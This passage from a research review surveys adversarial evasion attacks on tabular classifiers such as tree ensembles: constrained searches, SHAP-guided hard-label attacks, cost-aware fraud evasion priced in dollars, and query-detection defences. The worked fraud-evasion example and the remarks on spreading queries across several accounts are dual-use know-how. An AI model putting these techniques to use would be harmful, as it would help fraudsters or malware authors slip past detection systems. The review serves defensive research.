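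Simonetto and colleagues' attack, MoEvA2, builds the rules into the search. It uses the model's scores and a list of rules, and converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies it. For example, a web address's host name can't be longer than the whole address, so the penalty is max(0, host length − address length). The search starts with copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule, and repeatedly combines and mutates them. It keeps candidates with good trade-offs between a lower score for the original class, a smaller l2 distortion and a lower total penalty.

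They compared MoEvA2 on random forests with an extended version of Papernot and colleagues' tree search, which reads the trees but ignores the rules. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack changed the label, first ignoring the rules and then obeying them within the distortion limit:

| Dataset | Tree search, rules ignored | Tree search, valid | MoEvA2, rules ignored | MoEvA2, valid |
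|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 11.86 | 0 | 61.84 | 41.51 |
| Botnet traffic | 13.02 | 0 | 7.62 | 5.41 |
| Malware | 51.99 | 0 | 100 | 39.30 |
| Phishing addresses | 11.25 | 8.50 | 32.06 | 31.89 |

MoEvA2 could change the label of every malware record and could find valid variants of every record, but it found valid variants that also changed the label for only 39.30% of records. The tree search is therefore misleading either way, since it makes the malware forest look very vulnerable if the rules are not checked and perfectly safe if they are.

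These percentages are only lower bounds on the share of vulnerable records. On neural networks, MoEvA2 succeeded for 97.48% of the loans and all of the botnet traffic. The forests may be more robust, or their stepped scores may give the search less guidance. An exact attack could help settle which explanation is right. Linear rules fit into a mixed-integer program, and 326 of the 360 rules relating the botnet features are linear. The loan formula is nonlinear, so it would need an approximation or a different solver.

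Simonetto and colleagues also propose a defence that adds new features and requires them to stay consistent with the existing ones. Each new feature records whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. With these features, MoEvA2's success rate on the loan forest fell from 41.51% to 19.73%. Some of that protection may disappear if an attacker recalculates the new features after every change, because the search would then satisfy the extra rules automatically.

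### A hard-label attack built for tables

The attack in *Boundary on the Table*, from September 2025, is meant to handle numeric and categorical features using only labels. It relies on SHAP values, the feature contributions that TreeSHAP computes for tree models, and has three stages:

1. Change one feature at a time, favouring features with large SHAP values, and widen the changes until the label flips.
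2. Run a binary search between the last record with the original label and the first with another label.
3. Move features back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move that preserves the wrong label.

For a numeric feature, the program adds Gaussian noise and brings the result back into the allowed range, rounding it if necessary. For a category with current value v, it picks a new value v′ with probability proportional to

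exp(−(|s(v)| − |s(v′)|)² / 2σ²)

where s is the SHAP value and σ controls how far the search jumps. Suppose an Android phone has a SHAP value of 0.30 towards fraud, a tablet 0.28 towards fraud, and an iPhone 0.05 towards legitimate. With σ = 0.1, the program is 22 times as likely to try the tablet as the iPhone, although the iPhone would help the attacker more. The formula also ignores the sign, so it treats two categories with equally strong but opposite effects as neighbours.

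The SHAP ordering lets the program run a binary search over categories, but it doesn't make the search meaningful, because the label can change several times along the order. On a tree model, the search may also never meet its stopping condition, which is that the two records have nearly equal SHAP values. SHAP values on a tree model change in steps, as the scores do, so two records on opposite sides of a boundary will usually have different SHAP values however close together they are.

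It is also unclear how an attacker who sees only labels would get SHAP values. TreeSHAP needs access to the model itself, and general methods estimate the values from many predictions. The paper doesn't count these predictions among the attack's queries.

The experiments covered four tree models: XGBoost, CatBoost, a random forest and a single decision tree. The other models were logistic regression, two versions of the language model RoBERTa, and TabPFN, a neural network for small tables. The experiments did not include a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the Titanic, Balance-Scale and tic-tac-toe datasets, the attack succeeded on 100% of records for every tree model. It succeeded on 96.4% to 97.6% of the forest cover records and 95.7% to 96.1% of the credit card applications.

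The paper describes the attack as needing few queries, but it reports only iterations, with a limit of ten. On the forest cover and credit card data, the average is exactly ten for every tree model, so every run used all ten iterations. An iteration isn't necessarily one query, so these counts can't be compared with the query counts of HopSkipJump or OPT.

The comparison with earlier attacks is weak. The paper copies its baselines for the credit card data from other papers instead of running those attacks on its own models. Its only k-NN figure, a success rate of 55.49%, comes from a 2021 paper by Agarwal and Ratha. Their attack succeeded on 32.37% of records against a decision tree that was 84.97% accurate, while the new attack reached 95.73% against one that was 76.94% accurate. The gap may be due to the models as much as the attacks. The paper says HopSkipJump needs adapting for categories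 but doesn't test an adapted version.

The results tables also omit the distortion. Without a limit on distortion, an attacker could reach a 100% success rate by replacing the record with a genuine one from another class.

The paper says that every altered record obeys the rules of its dataset, because the program moves invalid values back into the permitted set. But the paper doesn't list those rules or report how many of the final records passed an independent check. In tic-tac-toe, a board can be impossible even when every square has a permitted value. X moves first, so X has either as many marks as O or one more, and changing a single X to an O, or an O to an X, always breaks this rule.

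A valid change to an input can alter the model's prediction without causing an error. Each example in Balance-Scale gives two weights and their distances from the pivot, and the class depends on which way the scale tips. Increasing a weight can change the true class, in which case the model's new prediction is correct.

### Pricing the changes

Even among valid records, the closest one may not be the cheapest for an attacker to produce. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace distance with a price. Each change to a feature has its own cost, and the total is

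c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Raising a feature can cost the attacker more than lowering it, and changing a category can be assigned any cost. If a successful attack is worth g and changing x to x′ costs c(x, x′), the attacker's profit is g − c(x, x′). An attacker may have the same fixed budget for each record, or may attack only when the profit is large enough.

For card fraud, Kireev and colleagues assume that disguising the device costs $0.10, registering a new email address costs $0.20, and obtaining another type of payment card costs $20. Consider a made-up detector that flags a payment when its fraud score is above 0.5:

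| Changes | Number of features | Fraud score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | $0 |
| Device | 1 | 0.70 | $0.10 |
| Email | 1 | 0.65 | $0.20 |
| Card | 1 | 0.40 | $20.00 |
| Device and email | 2 | 0.45 | $0.30 |

Changing the card is the smallest distortion that works, because it alters only one feature. Changing the device and email alters two features but costs $0.30 instead of $20. If the fraud is worth $15, the attacker loses $5 by changing the card and makes $14.70 by changing the device and email. A defender who measured only the number of changed features would protect the card type and miss the profitable attack.

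Kireev and colleagues' attack uses scores and changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that improves the score most per dollar. Here, changing the device reduces the fraud score by 1 point per dollar, changing the email by 0.75 and changing the card by only 0.02. The attack therefore changes the device first and then the email, which is the cheapest solution.

A tree's score changes in steps, which can mislead the attack. If neither the device nor the email affected the score until both had changed, each change would appear worthless on its own, and the attack would buy the card instead, spending 67 times as much as necessary. Across logistic regression, boosted trees and the neural network TabNet, the attack spent 1.8 times the minimum on average. The median was exactly the minimum, but a few attacks spent more than 100 times as much, and mistakes like this one may explain some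 of them.

With a budget of $10, which is too little to buy a new card, the attack disguised 45% of the fraudulent transactions on average across the three models. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

These results depend on the prices, which Kireev and colleagues estimated partly from darknet markets. They also chose features that the attacker could change independently, so the experiments don't test rules like the loan formula. Their defensive training method needs gradients, so it can't be used on boosted trees. An exact attack on tree ensembles would be easier to adapt, because the attacker's prices could replace the distances in its mixed-integer program.

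### Benchmarks since 2025

Most recent tests of tabular attacks focus on neural networks. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on four models and 11 datasets, some with categorical features. It measures how often the attacks succeed, how many features they change, how far the altered record is from the original and how unusual it is. But all five attacks use gradients, so they can't run directly on tree ensembles or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

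*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies constrained attacks, including a later version of MoEvA2, to large pretrained networks for tables. It reports that adversarial records crafted on these networks can also fool random forests and XGBoost, but this transfer attack doesn't show how well a direct query attack on the trees would do. Silva and colleagues ran query attacks on a boosted model with only four features. There still seems to be no benchmark that runs query attacks on many tree ensembles, enforces the data's constraints and compares the results with exact minima.

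Such a benchmark would also have to decide which rules to include. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), Simonetto and colleagues' method was the only earlier tabular attack to support relationships between features. The paper also notes that some companies have staff who check suspicious records by hand, so a record can satisfy every written rule and still be rejected.

### Limits on queries

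Kireev and colleagues price the changes to a record but not the queries used to find them. Their attack can need thousands of queries. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per query, 3,000 queries would cost $3, ten times the price of the changes in the example. In fraud detection, a query may be a real payment that the attacker has to fund.

Rate limits also slow an attacker. A hard-label attack that needs 20,000 queries would take 200 days on an account limited to 100 queries a day. Rashid and Such assume that any deployed malware detector would have such a limit, but that an attacker may control several accounts.

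*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to make attacks use more queries. It trains many models on different subsets of the features and randomly chooses a few to answer each query. An attacker may then get different labels for the same record, which disrupts a binary search. If each answer has a 5% chance of being misleading, a ten-step search has about a 40% chance of including at least one misleading answer. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this takes more queries. The evidence so far comes from synthetic data and a line-search attack.

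Another defence looks for runs of similar queries, since query attacks tend to submit many slightly different versions of one input. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting these runs by keeping a history of queries. The detectors in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) store only the last 50 queries, yet they usually caught a standard gradient attack on its second query. They took slightly longer to catch Square Attack.

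Catching standard attacks is much easier than catching an attacker who expects a detector. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), which deals only with images, describes several ways researchers have evaded published detectors and demonstrates another. The paper's own detector also checks whether the model's scores follow a pattern over time. It detected nearly all the attacks tested, including HopSkipJump and Square Attack, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%.

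False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) prove upper bounds on the detection rate that describe this trade-off for a general class of detectors in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The problem could be worse for tables than for photographs because two honest customers can easily have the same device, card type and email provider, so near-identical records are weaker evidence of an attack.

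Rashid and Such tested detectors on tabular data, using three malware datasets with between 10,000 and 58,975 binary features. Three existing detectors performed poorly, and the label-only attack still evaded most of the protected models more than 60% of the time. Their own detector, MalProtect, combines query similarity with other signs of an attack, such as an unusual number of features or a combination of features that rarely occurs in real programs. It kept the evasion rate below about 20% and typically detected an attack within two to seven queries.

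That is a large improvement, but the attack added features in bulk, which is the kind of anomaly MalProtect is designed to detect. Rashid and Such also designed an attack with full knowledge of the detector. It did little better, but they tested it on only one model, a neural network. The main experiments used neural networks, voting ensembles and systems that switch between models. None tested a random forest, a boosted ensemble or a nearest-neighbour classifier on its own. MalProtect examines queries before they reach the model, so it could protect a tree ensemble without modification. How well it would work there is unknown, because an attacker chooses each query based on the model's earlier answers.
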